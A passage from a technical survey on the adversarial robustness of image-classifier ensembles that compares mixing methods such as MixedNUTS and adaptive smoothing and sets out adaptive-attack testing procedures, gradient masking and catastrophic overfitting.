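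The obvious loss, the cross-entropy of the mixture's prediction, gives misleading feedback on training images. Under ten-step PGD, the robust ResNet-18 classified 93.01% of its training images correctly but only 45.55% of test images. When a test image is perturbed to fool the robust model, that model is probably wrong and the standard model is probably right, so α should be low. But both models are probably right on a training image perturbed the same way, so the loss is small for any α. The mixing network therefore never learns to choose the standard model in these cases, and may end up favouring the robust model everywhere.

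Another option is to give each training input a target of 0 if the standard model should handle it and 1 if the robust model should, depending on whether and how the input was attacked. The binary cross-entropy loss measures how far α is from this target. This loss avoids the problem with the training images, but it counts all inputs equally, even those that the mixture gets right at any weight.

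Bai and colleagues combine the two:

loss = c₁ · CE + c₂ · BCE + c₃ · CE · BCE

where CE is the mixture's cross-entropy and BCE is the binary loss. The product puts more emphasis on getting α right where the mixture is doing badly. The best of the settings they tried was c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1.5 and c₃ = 0.2. With these values, the binary loss has a multiplier of 1.502 on an image where CE is 0.01, and of 1.9 where CE is 2.

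The choice of loss made less difference than one would expect from the argument. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD for a mixture of a standard ResNet-18 and the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. For each row, Bai and colleagues adjusted the weights to give 90% clean accuracy.

| How α is set | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 52.6% |
| Mixing network, cross-entropy only | 54.4% |
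| Mixing network, binary loss only | 54.5% |
| Mixing network, best combination | 55.1% |
| Best combination, with the sigmoid's input doubled | 55.7% |

Cross-entropy alone did nearly as well as the best combination of losses, and all twelve combinations ranged only from 52.8% to 55.1%. The other losses may have had less to fix because every mixing network in this test had an extra layer that normalised its output. Bai and colleagues added this layer to stop the network from always favouring the robust model.

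This is the best-controlled measurement of what a separate weight for each input adds, because the base models and clean accuracy are the same throughout. The gain under PGD is at most about three points, and there is no matching comparison under AutoAttack.

### Main results

Adaptive smoothing reached the following accuracies at a budget of 8/255 with the best base models available at the time. The robust member is a WideResNet-70-16 in both cases, and the standard member is a ResNet-152.

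| Dataset | Clean, robust model | Clean, adaptive smoothing | AutoAttack, robust model | AutoAttack, adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 95.23% | 70.69% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 85.21% | 42.67% | 38.72% |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture gained 2.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.6 points of robustness. Bai and colleagues present this as 29.3% fewer errors on clean images, with 96.3% of the robustness retained. On CIFAR-100, the mixture recovered 10.0 points of the 16.2-point gap in clean accuracy between the robust and standard models and lost 4.0 points of robustness.

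Results varied when the robust model was weaker. On CIFAR-100, a mixture with an older robust network raised clean accuracy from 69.17% to 80.90% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.98% to 32.94%, about the same tradeoff as with the better network. On CIFAR-10, the mixture with the TRADES network did worse. Its clean accuracy rose by less than seven points, from 84.92% to 91.51%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by ten, from 53.09% to 42.78%. The same mixture still scored 56.29% under 20-step PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the loss.

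### Comparison with MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS used the same two base models on CIFAR-100, which allows a direct comparison. The last column is the clean accuracy gained over the robust model alone, divided by the robust accuracy lost. The figures for the plain average and for the version of MixedNUTS tuned on 100 images come from 1,000 test images, so their ratios are approximate.

| CIFAR-100 mixture | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean points gained per robust point lost |
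|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 77.6% | 39.9% | 0.9 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 2.5 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 9.0 |
| MixedNUTS, tuned on 100 images | 85.1% | 39.5% | 3.1 |

MixedNUTS has a far better ratio of clean accuracy gained to robustness lost. Adaptive smoothing, however, gains more clean accuracy in total. It is 2.1 points more accurate than MixedNUTS on clean images and 3.1 points less accurate under attack. Each further point of clean accuracy tends to lower robustness by more than the last, so the method that gains more clean accuracy will have the worse ratio even if it is just as good.

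The MixedNUTS version tuned on 100 images can be compared more fairly with adaptive smoothing, because the two have nearly the same clean accuracy. MixedNUTS was 0.8 points more accurate under attack, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. The two methods are therefore about equal at that level of clean accuracy, even though MixedNUTS needs no third network.

Both methods clearly beat the plain average. Part of adaptive smoothing's advantage may come from rescaling the logits, since MixedNUTS gets its whole advantage from reshaping the models' outputs. Testing the rescaled models with a fixed weight would separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of setting the weight for each input.

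### Later schemes

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also adjust a combination to each input. Their tests vary widely in strength, and none directly extends adaptive smoothing by training a better mixing network for one standard and one robust model.

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 mixture keeps the weight between its standard and robust members fixed, but inside each member a router picks one of four ResNet-18s for each input. With α = 0.7 and joint training, the mixture has 92.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 74.62% under 50-step PGD and 54.55% under AutoAttack. But when they ran AutoAttack against the standard member alone, the perturbations reduced the whole mixture's accuracy to 45.55%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.55%. That attacking the whole mixture directly was less effective suggests gradient masking, plausibly caused by the router's abrupt choice between networks.

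*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) combines nine ResNet-18s, one pretrained on clean images, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD. A small network takes the image's pixels and outputs a weight for each ResNet, which is used to sum their logits. All ten networks are then trained together. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.19% on clean images and 64.2% under 100-step PGD with three restarts at 8/255.

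The attack behind those figures left an undefended ResNet-50 with 44.86% accuracy. In the adaptive smoothing experiments, 20 steps of PGD at the same budget reduced a standard ResNet-18 to 0.10%. Something must have weakened the attack in the newer experiments, so the 64.2% is a poor measure of the system's robustness. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that falling accuracy under stronger attacks rules out gradient masking, but the undefended networks' accuracy also falls slightly, yet stays higher than it should. The tests did not include AutoAttack.

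Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, weigh an image against altered copies of itself. Their setting is a model that keeps updating itself on unlabelled test images, some of which an attacker has perturbed. The system makes four copies of each image with random changes such as blurring, which tend to weaken a perturbation. In the version called SAFER-A, the weight of the original image depends on

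s = 1 − cos(features of the original, average features of the copies)

The weight falls as s rises, because an attacked image should differ more from its blurred copies than a clean one does. With the published settings, the weight is 0.51 when the features match exactly and 0.28 when they are at right angles.

On a set of paintings, SAFER-A had 82.60% accuracy on clean images and 48.44% when every image carried a PGD perturbation made against a separate model. The simpler version, which doesn't adjust the mixing weight for each image, had 80.06% and 71.74%. Adjusting the weight therefore raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 23. An attacked original image keeps at least a quarter of the weight, which is probably too much.

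Koziak and Guo also tried an attack designed for their defence. The attack averages its gradient over several random sets of copies, and with four sets per step it reduced every version to about 6–9%. They describe this as a negative result and limit their claims to attackers who have no access to the deployed model.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a less closely related method, which changes a robust model's final layer so that it assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features. Each centre combines a stored average for the class with an average from the current batch of test images, grouped by the original classifier's predictions. The rule for combining the two averages is fixed after training, but the centres change with the batch. On the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, the method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from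 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. A mixed classifier does the reverse, giving up some robust accuracy to gain clean accuracy.

Grouping by predicted class makes the output jump when a prediction changes, so ordinary gradient attacks are unreliable. Wang therefore attacked two substitutes, the original classifier and a smooth version of the new one, and tried the resulting perturbations on the real system. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on it. These tests are more careful than those of most other methods, but the 2.3-point gain could still disappear under an attack that handles the jumps better.

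## Testing an ensemble with attacks that fit its design

An ensemble can defeat an attack without being robust. PGD relies on gradients, so it can fail when an ensemble contains a step with no useful gradient, picks its members at random, or combines their outputs by a discontinuous rule, as Wang's nearest-centre method does. Many ensembles therefore need to be tested with an adaptive attack, designed for the specific ensemble, which can lower the measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

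### The testing procedure

A tester who has the ensemble's weights and code can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. The attacker should know the whole design, including the probability of each random choice, but not how the next random choice will turn out.
2. Attack the whole ensemble, from the pixels to the final label.
3. Look for steps with a zero or misleading gradient, such as votes, sorting, rounding and one-hot outputs. Replace them with smooth stand-ins when computing gradients, and test the resulting images on the real ensemble. This technique, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, goes by the name of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
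4. If the ensemble is random, average the gradient over many random draws at each attack step. The usual name for this is expectation over transformation (EOT).
5. Make perturbations against each member and against simplified versions of the ensemble, and try them on the real one.
6. Run a black-box attack, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack.
7. Count an image as robust only if every attack has failed on it.
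8. Save the final images, and use a separate program to check that they are within the budget and fool the original ensemble.

A black-box attack that beats a gradient attack is a clear warning of gradient masking, because the gradient attack has more information and should do better. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, compared the two kinds of attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. PGD lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 42%, while a version of PGD that estimated the gradient from the network's outputs lowered it only to 53%.

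Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) report the opposite pattern in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They shuffle the pixels within each block of an image according to a secret key and train a vision transformer on the shuffled images. On CIFAR-10, this model kept at least 93.78% accuracy against AutoAttack's gradient attacks run without the key, but only 0.43% against Square Attack, which doesn't need the key.

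Another check is to remove the perturbation budget. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can turn the image into anything, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a small network that still had 16% accuracy under PGD with momentum and no budget, a sign that the attack was failing. Running several similar gradient attacks doesn't help much in such a case, because the same obstacle can stop all of them.

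### Replacing the steps that block gradients

MixedNUTS has two parts that hinder an attack. The standard model's one-hot output has no gradient, because a small change to the image either leaves the label alone or switches it. The reshaping of the robust model's logits does have a gradient, but it is close to zero wherever the clamping function is nearly flat. Bai and colleagues therefore compute gradients through a differentiable copy of the mixture:

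log[ (1 − a) g + a (0.9 h₀ + 0.1 h) ]

Here g is the standard model's ordinary probabilities, and h₀ and h are the robust model's probabilities before and after reshaping. Keeping a tenth of h lets the attack partly account for the reshaping. The copy has its own mixing weight, a, found by the usual search with the reshaping switched off, because the real weights are all above 0.98 and would leave the standard model almost no influence on the copy.

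Bai and colleagues use the copy in two ways. In the transfer version, the attack computes both its loss and its gradient on the copy, and then tries the perturbed images on MixedNUTS. In the direct version, the attacked model outputs

copy + constant(MixedNUTS − copy)

The two copies cancel, so this equals the real MixedNUTS output. But the software treats the part in brackets as a constant when it computes gradients, so the gradient comes entirely from the copy outside the brackets. The direct version works with existing attack programs, and Bai and colleagues used it for their RobustBench entry. Both versions run all four parts of AutoAttack.

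| Dataset | Robust member alone | MixedNUTS, direct version | MixedNUTS, transfer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 41.91% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 58.62% | 58.50% |

The transfer version is slightly stronger on all three datasets. With it, Square Attack fooled no image that the gradient attacks had missed.

To see how much the bypass mattered, Bai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test with only the one-hot step bypassed, so the attack had to follow the gradient through the full reshaping. Measured robust accuracy rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, which would have made the mixture look slightly more robust than its own robust member. Square Attack, a black-box attack, revealed the problem by finding 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. But the 1.17-point difference amounts to 117 of the 10,000 test images,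 so those 12 were only a small part of the error.

A similar obstacle affected MeanSparse, a modification of a single network that replaces features close to their average value with the average itself. Small changes to those features then have no effect and no gradient. The leading robust network on CIFAR-100 has 42.67% robust accuracy. With MeanSparse added, RobustBench lists it at 44.78% under AutoAttack, but at 42.25% once APGD uses a smooth stand-in for the replacement step. The apparent gain of 2.1 points became a loss of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the modified network also scored below the original under the adapted attack.

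### An independent attack on MixedNUTS

Developers who test their own defence may stop looking too soon, so attacks by other people are valuable. Xie and colleagues included MixedNUTS in their tests of the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), a form of PGD that tries to raise

p_w − p_y

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_w is the highest probability of any wrong one. The gradient of this loss combines two pushes, one away from the correct class and one towards its strongest rival, and weights them by the two probabilities. PMA spends the first 25 of its 100 steps on one of the two terms alone, which gives it a better starting point for the full loss.

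The table compares MixedNUTS with a robust Swin-L on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. The first four rows show ordinary PGD with different losses.

| Attack | MixedNUTS | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 67.55% | 59.47% |
| PGD, DLR | 61.05% | 59.80% |
| PGD, margin between logits | 59.79% | 59.31% |
| PGD, margin between probabilities | 59.20% | 57.97% |
| PMA | 58.65% | 57.35% |
| AutoAttack | 58.31% | 57.26% |
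| PMA and targeted APGD together | 58.22% | 57.20% |

PMA alone was slightly weaker than AutoAttack against MixedNUTS. Combined with targeted APGD, it was only 0.09 points stronger. This result supports the robustness that Bai and colleagues report, but the test isn't fully independent. Xie and colleagues took their models from the RobustBench leaderboard, so their attacks presumably used the gradient bypass built into the MixedNUTS entry and would share any weakness it has.

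Adaptive smoothing held up slightly less well when Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks against ten leading CIFAR-10 models. Its robust accuracy fell to 67.07%, 0.99 points below its AutoAttack result. The other nine models, all single networks, lost between 0.07 and 0.18 points. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated the mixture's robustness the most, but by only about one point. The test did not include MixedNUTS.

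### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A much larger drop came from a defence that builds an ensemble inside one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024, and reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The defence has three parts:

- It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and feeds the whole stack to the network.
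- Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce their own logits.
- A rule called CrossMax combines these logits. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts from each class the highest value that any layer gives it. The final score of a class is its third-highest remaining value, so one badly fooled layer can't dominate.

The defence also seemed to pass an informal test. When an attack with no limit on perturbation size starts from a blank image and aims for the label "cat", it produces cat-like features. Many robust models behave like this, and the result suggested that gradients were guiding the attack properly.

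Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at 8/255. They used 100 test images and, because the defence is random, averaged ten runs. Each attack in rows four to six adds something to the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
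| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing CrossMax removed more than 21 points. Perturbations made against the simplified copy fooled the real defence more often than perturbations made against the defence itself. This is another sign of masking, since attacking a different model should give no advantage. The APGD attack also started with three times the allowed perturbation size and gradually reduced it to the limit, which helped it find a good direction early.

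Two existing checks would have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes in every direction. Holding the random choices fixed made the loss much smoother, so most of the spikes came from the randomness. They also applied a unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test input has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should always succeed on this altered model, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time.

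Testing a random defence requires two further precautions. First, the tester should attack even the images that the model got wrong before any perturbation, because the model may get them right on the next run. Second, the tester should use enough random draws to estimate each gradient. Zhang and colleagues used 100 draws per step in the APGD attack and found no consistent benefit from more.

Attacks can contain mistakes too. An earlier version of the re-evaluation ran several attack stages in a row, measuring each stage's budget from the previous stage's result. As a result, the perturbations were up to ten times larger than allowed, and the published robust accuracy was too low. Fort found the error. The corrected PGD attack writes its images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence and data.

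### Choosing a member at random

Some ensembles run one randomly chosen member on each image, which takes no more computation than a single network. In theory, this can also improve robustness, because an attacker must fix the perturbation before knowing which member will run. Suppose that two members can each be fooled on every image, but never by the same perturbation. Either member alone has a robust accuracy of zero, but choosing between them at random gives 50%.

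In 2020, Pinot and colleagues modeled attack and defense as a game and showed that a random classifier can be more robust than any fixed one if the attacker follows a fixed strategy. Meunier and colleagues removed this restriction on the attacker in 2021. Pinot and colleagues also trained such ensembles and reported that a pair of networks had about 15% higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than one adversarially trained network.

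Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this gain came from the attack used to measure it. Pinot and colleagues had used perturbations that raise the average of the members' losses, weighted by the probability of choosing each member. The perturbation that raises this average most may not fool any member, even though the average seems the right target for a random defence and can be computed exactly when there are only a few members.

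The two classifiers in the plane from the section on measuring diversity show why. The first is right when the first coordinate is positive, and the second is right when the second coordinate is positive. Suppose the ensemble chooses each with probability one half, the input is at (0.8, 0.8) and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. Moving it to (−0.2, 0.8) fools the first classifier and cuts the ensemble's expected accuracy to 50%. PGD on the average loss instead moves the input diagonally to about (0.09, 0.09), where both classifiers are still right. If the coordinates serve as logits, the average cross-entropy is 0.65 there, compared with 0.58 at (−0.2, 0.8). The ensemble therefore appears perfectly robust even though the attack has maximised its loss.

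Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear members, each step of this attack is the same as a PGD step against a single classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights. That classifier may not resemble any member. As with an ordinary ensemble, the attack may also stall if the members' gradients cancel.

Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works on expected accuracy instead of average loss. For linear members, it does the following:

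1. Start with no perturbation, and take the members in order of probability, with the most likely first.
2. For each member, add enough of the direction that best fools it to carry the image across its decision boundary, and scale the total to the budget.
3. Keep the new perturbation if the ensemble's expected accuracy is no higher than before.

When the members of an ensemble are linear and all classify an image correctly, ARC always finds an allowed perturbation that fools at least one of them, if one exists. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee. For deep networks, ARC estimates the direction towards each member's decision boundary and repeats the process. When attacked with ARC, ensembles trained with Pinot and colleagues' method were less robust than a single adversarially trained network for five architectures on CIFAR-10, from ResNet-20 to WideResNet-28-4.

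Random choice can still help, and for two members it is easy to work out when. Let S be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same perturbation. If the two members are equally likely to run, then

ensemble's failure rate = average of the members' failure rates − S/2

With two members that each fail on 50% of images and an S of 20%, the ensemble fails on 40%. If the members fail on 45% and 70% with the same S, the ensemble fails on 47.5%, and using the better member alone would be safer. The ensemble beats both members only if S is larger than the difference between their failure rates. The clean accuracy of a random choice is the average of the members' clean accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the better member. Averaging the members' probabilities can give a higher clean accuracy than either member.

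Dbouk and Shanbhag returned to these ensembles in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), which introduces a stronger version of ARC for ensembles that choose each member with equal probability. Across several architectures and training methods on CIFAR-10, this version was more effective than the original ARC and than adapted forms of PGD and other single-model attacks.

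### Random ensembles that AutoAttack can't measure

Choosing members at random also weakens black-box attacks, which matters because they are the usual check for gradient masking. Square Attack keeps a change to the input if it makes the classifier's output worse. When each query may go to a different member, the attack can't separate the effect of its change from the effect of switching members.

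Boytsov and colleagues studied ensembles that also mask their gradients. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the cleaning network on adversarial examples for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The cleaning network barely changes the image, and every step in it is differentiable. Yet gradient attacks on the combined model mostly fail, and they found no numerical fault that explained why.

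To bypass the front end, they computed gradients as if it weren't there. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, for classifiers that had no adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD, bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | not applicable |
| One ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | 76% | not applicable |
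| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, the random choice stops Square Attack, and the two together stop both, although the ensemble has almost no robustness.

The most extreme result came from classifiers that already had adversarial training at a small budget of 2/255. A random ensemble of three, with front ends, had 94.4% clean accuracy and 90.8% under AutoAttack, 17 points above the RobustBench leader. Boytsov and colleagues then made perturbations against the classifiers without their front ends and tried them on the full ensemble, which lowered its accuracy to 18.2%. Square Attack had exposed some of the weakness in a single model of this kind, lowering its accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%, but it changed the ensemble's accuracy by less than two points. A plot of accuracy against budget still showed the masking, because accuracy fell slowly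 and didn't reach zero even when the attack could change every pixel by the full range.

AutoAttack can work well against random ensembles that don't mask their gradients. Boytsov and colleagues tested random choices among three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. Plain PGD left accuracy at 64% to 67%, well above the members' average of 30% to 52%. AutoAttack, which averaged its gradients over random draws, left it at 29% to 47%. Users have to select this version themselves, since the standard version only prints an easily missed warning when given a random model. The version for random models also leaves out Square Attack.

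These results cast doubt on the robustness reported for the ensemble that Iijima and colleagues built from their encrypted transformers. The ensemble averages three or four of its four members, chosen at random for each query, which raised accuracy under Square Attack from 0.43% to 76.50%. They compare its 76.29% accuracy under AutoAttack favourably with the RobustBench leaders. But Boytsov and colleagues' unprotected ResNet-18s also had 76% accuracy under Square Attack when chosen at random, and ordinary PGD reduced it to 2%. The encrypted ensemble's robustness therefore depends on the keys staying secret. Shuffling pixels has an exact gradient, so an attacker with the keys could run ordinary PGD.

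A random ensemble's score also depends on how the tester combines attacks. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, drew voters from eight CIFAR-10 defences and scored each ensemble by the mean of its clean and robust accuracy. The best ensemble with equal probabilities scored 77.25% when the attacker had to use one attack for the whole test set. The best score was 57.55% when the attacker could use the most successful attack for each image.

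Mahmood and colleagues also tried to choose better probabilities. They tested every combination of members against every attack, then solved for the probabilities that gave the highest accuracy against the worst of those attacks. This protects only against the attacks they tested. When the attacker could choose the attack for each image, the only version that reliably beat equal probabilities was one that could reject an input when the vote was tied. It scored 76% on CIFAR-10, with rejected adversarial examples counted as successes for the defence.

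They did not run single networks through that stricter test. One of the eight defences was a WideResNet-28-10 trained with synthetic images. Xie and colleagues measured a network of that type at 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% under AutoAttack. The mean of those two figures is 79.9%, which is higher than the ensemble's mean, and the network never rejects an input.

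## Checking robustness to attacks not used in training

A defence can pass a careful test at one norm and budget and still fail against an attack that its builder never tried. It may have overfitted to one attack method, so that a different way of searching the same perturbation ball defeats it. It may have overfitted to its training images, so that it resists attacks on those far better than attacks on new ones. Or it may resist every attack within its training budget but fail when the attacker switches to another norm or a larger budget. A test for one of these problems can easily miss the others.

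Combining models adds parts that can overfit. MixedNUTS has only four tuned parameters, and its accuracy mostly held up on images outside the tuning set. Adaptive smoothing has a mixing network trained on attacked images, so it has much more capacity to overfit.

### Training attack against test attack

Bai and colleagues trained three versions of the mixing network for each dataset, with attack budgets that varied at random, and tested them all at 8/255. The versions differ in the attack that produced the training images:

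- Gray-box PGD uses the gradients of the two base models, but not the gradient of the mixing network. In the tests, it takes 20 steps.
- White-box PGD is the same attack with the gradient of the whole mixture, so it can also change the image to move the mixing weight α.
- The AutoAttack version trains on the two APGD attacks, so FAB and Square Attack appear only in the test.

The last column of the table is a version of AutoAttack with an extra loss term that tries to lower α.

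| Dataset | Mixing network trained on | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, lowering α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gray-box PGD | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box PGD | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack's APGD | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gray-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
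| CIFAR-100 | White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack's APGD | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

Under AutoAttack, the robust models alone have 53.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.98% on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100, the network trained on gray-box PGD loses 9.5 points when the same attack can also use the gradient of α. The budget and the number of steps don't change, so the loss comes from perturbations that mislead the mixing network. On CIFAR-10 the loss is only 0.6 points. The CIFAR-100 mixture gains twice as much clean accuracy over its robust member as the CIFAR-10 mixture does, which suggests that the mixing network has more influence on CIFAR-100 and that an attacker can gain more by targeting it.

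AutoAttack lowers the CIFAR-100 figure further, to 23.54%. Some of that fall comes from AutoAttack being a stronger attack rather than from overfitting. The robust model alone drops by 3.9 points between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, from 40.86% to 36.98%, while the mixture trained on gray-box PGD drops by 16.5 points.

Comparing the rows within one column avoids this problem, because the test attack stays the same. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-100 mixture's accuracy rises from 23.54% to 32.94% when the mixing network has trained on APGD, but its clean accuracy falls by 3.1 points. Most of its weakness therefore came from unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10 the same change adds only 2.7 points, and the mixture stays 10.3 points below its robust member, so something else must explain most of that gap. The mixing network may generalize poorly to new images even when it has trained on the attack, or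 the standard model may have too much influence where the robust model's margin is small, but the table doesn't show which.

The extra loss term in the last column makes little difference. It lowers accuracy by at most 0.32 points and raises it slightly in one row.

AutoAttack is a weak test of how a classifier trained on APGD handles unfamiliar attacks. It runs FAB and Square Attack only on images on which APGD failed to fool the classifier, and Bai and colleagues found that Square Attack changed very few predictions for their strongest mixtures. All four attacks in AutoAttack also use the same norm and perturbation budget. Any defence developed against AutoAttack can adapt to it over time, so Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on RobustBench entries.

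### Detectors of adversarial inputs

The mixing network is an adapted detector of adversarial inputs, and such detectors have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew the design and the weights, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

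Like the mixing network, two of the detectors learn from attacked images. One adds an extra class for adversarial inputs to the classifier, and the other is a separate two-way classifier. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98%, respectively, of perturbations by an attacker unaware of the detectors.

To attack the separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function. Each of the N ordinary classes keeps its logit, and an extra class gets the score

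(Z_D + 1) × (highest ordinary logit)

where Z_D is the detector's logit, positive when it considers the input adversarial. If the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An attacker can then run a standard attack on this function and aim for any ordinary class other than the correct one. Success means that the classifier is wrong and the detector silent.

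The attack succeeded on every image, and so did a direct attack on the classifier with the extra class. The average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 without a defence to 2.31 and 2.26 respectively. On CIFAR-10, the detectors were already poor against an attacker unaware of them. When they caught 70% of attacks, they also wrongly flagged 40% of clean images.

White-box PGD on adaptive smoothing works in the same way, since it follows one gradient through the base models and the mixing network together. But a mistake by the mixing network does less damage than a mistake by a detector. A fooled detector usually passes the input to a standard classifier with no robustness, while a mixture can still rely partly on its robust member. Even the CIFAR-100 mixture trained on the weakest attack kept 23.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost two thirds of its robust member's accuracy.

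Detectors trained on known attacks are still in use. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) studies systems that look for malicious network traffic. An adversarially trained ensemble sorts traffic into normal, malicious and adversarial, and a further classifier names the type of adversarial attack. The average share of adversarial samples that passed as normal fell from 41% to 3%. But all the adversarial samples came from attacks on one separate neural network, so they resemble those of Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker. Alatawi limits the claim to this setting, and the result doesn't show much about how the ensemble would do against an attacker who targets it directly.

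### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can overfit to its attack so badly that the classifier loses all robustness. The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM needs one extra gradient computation per update, compared with ten for ten-step PGD, which makes it attractive for training several ensemble members.

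In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter use the term catastrophic overfitting for a failure in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that accuracy under FGSM rises at the same moment, so someone who monitors only FGSM, the training attack, will think the network has improved.

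FGSM checks a single point at the edge of the ball. Suppose that the loss in the direction of the attack is

0.1 + 8d(1 − d)

where d is the share of the budget used. The loss rises at d = 0, so FGSM jumps to d = 1, where the loss is 0.1 again. Halfway there it is 2.1, and PGD finds that point because it takes smaller steps. Training on FGSM examples rewards a network for bending its loss in this way, which is a form of gradient masking.

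Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, recorded one such collapse in a Swin transformer on ImageNet at 4/255. The network was nearly as robust as the alternatives until epoch 43 of 100. At epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

That run already used the best-known remedy, a random starting point for the FGSM step. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. For example, if the start is drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball and the step equals the full budget, the average squared change per pixel value after clipping is two thirds of what it is for FGSM without a random start. But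 training still collapses with a larger budget or step. They also report that FGSM training without early stopping ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for training on ten-step PGD.

In longer training, a random start may only postpone the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to epoch 70. The paper's remedy is to start each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. *SORA* (2026) lists many later remedies, which suggests that the problem persists. They include penalties on abnormal adversarial examples and, in a 2025 method, a step size for each image that depends on how closely the starting noise matches the gradient direction.

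The simplest precaution is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images throughout training and return to an earlier version of the network if the accuracy collapses. Wong and colleagues found that this rescued failed runs to some extent.

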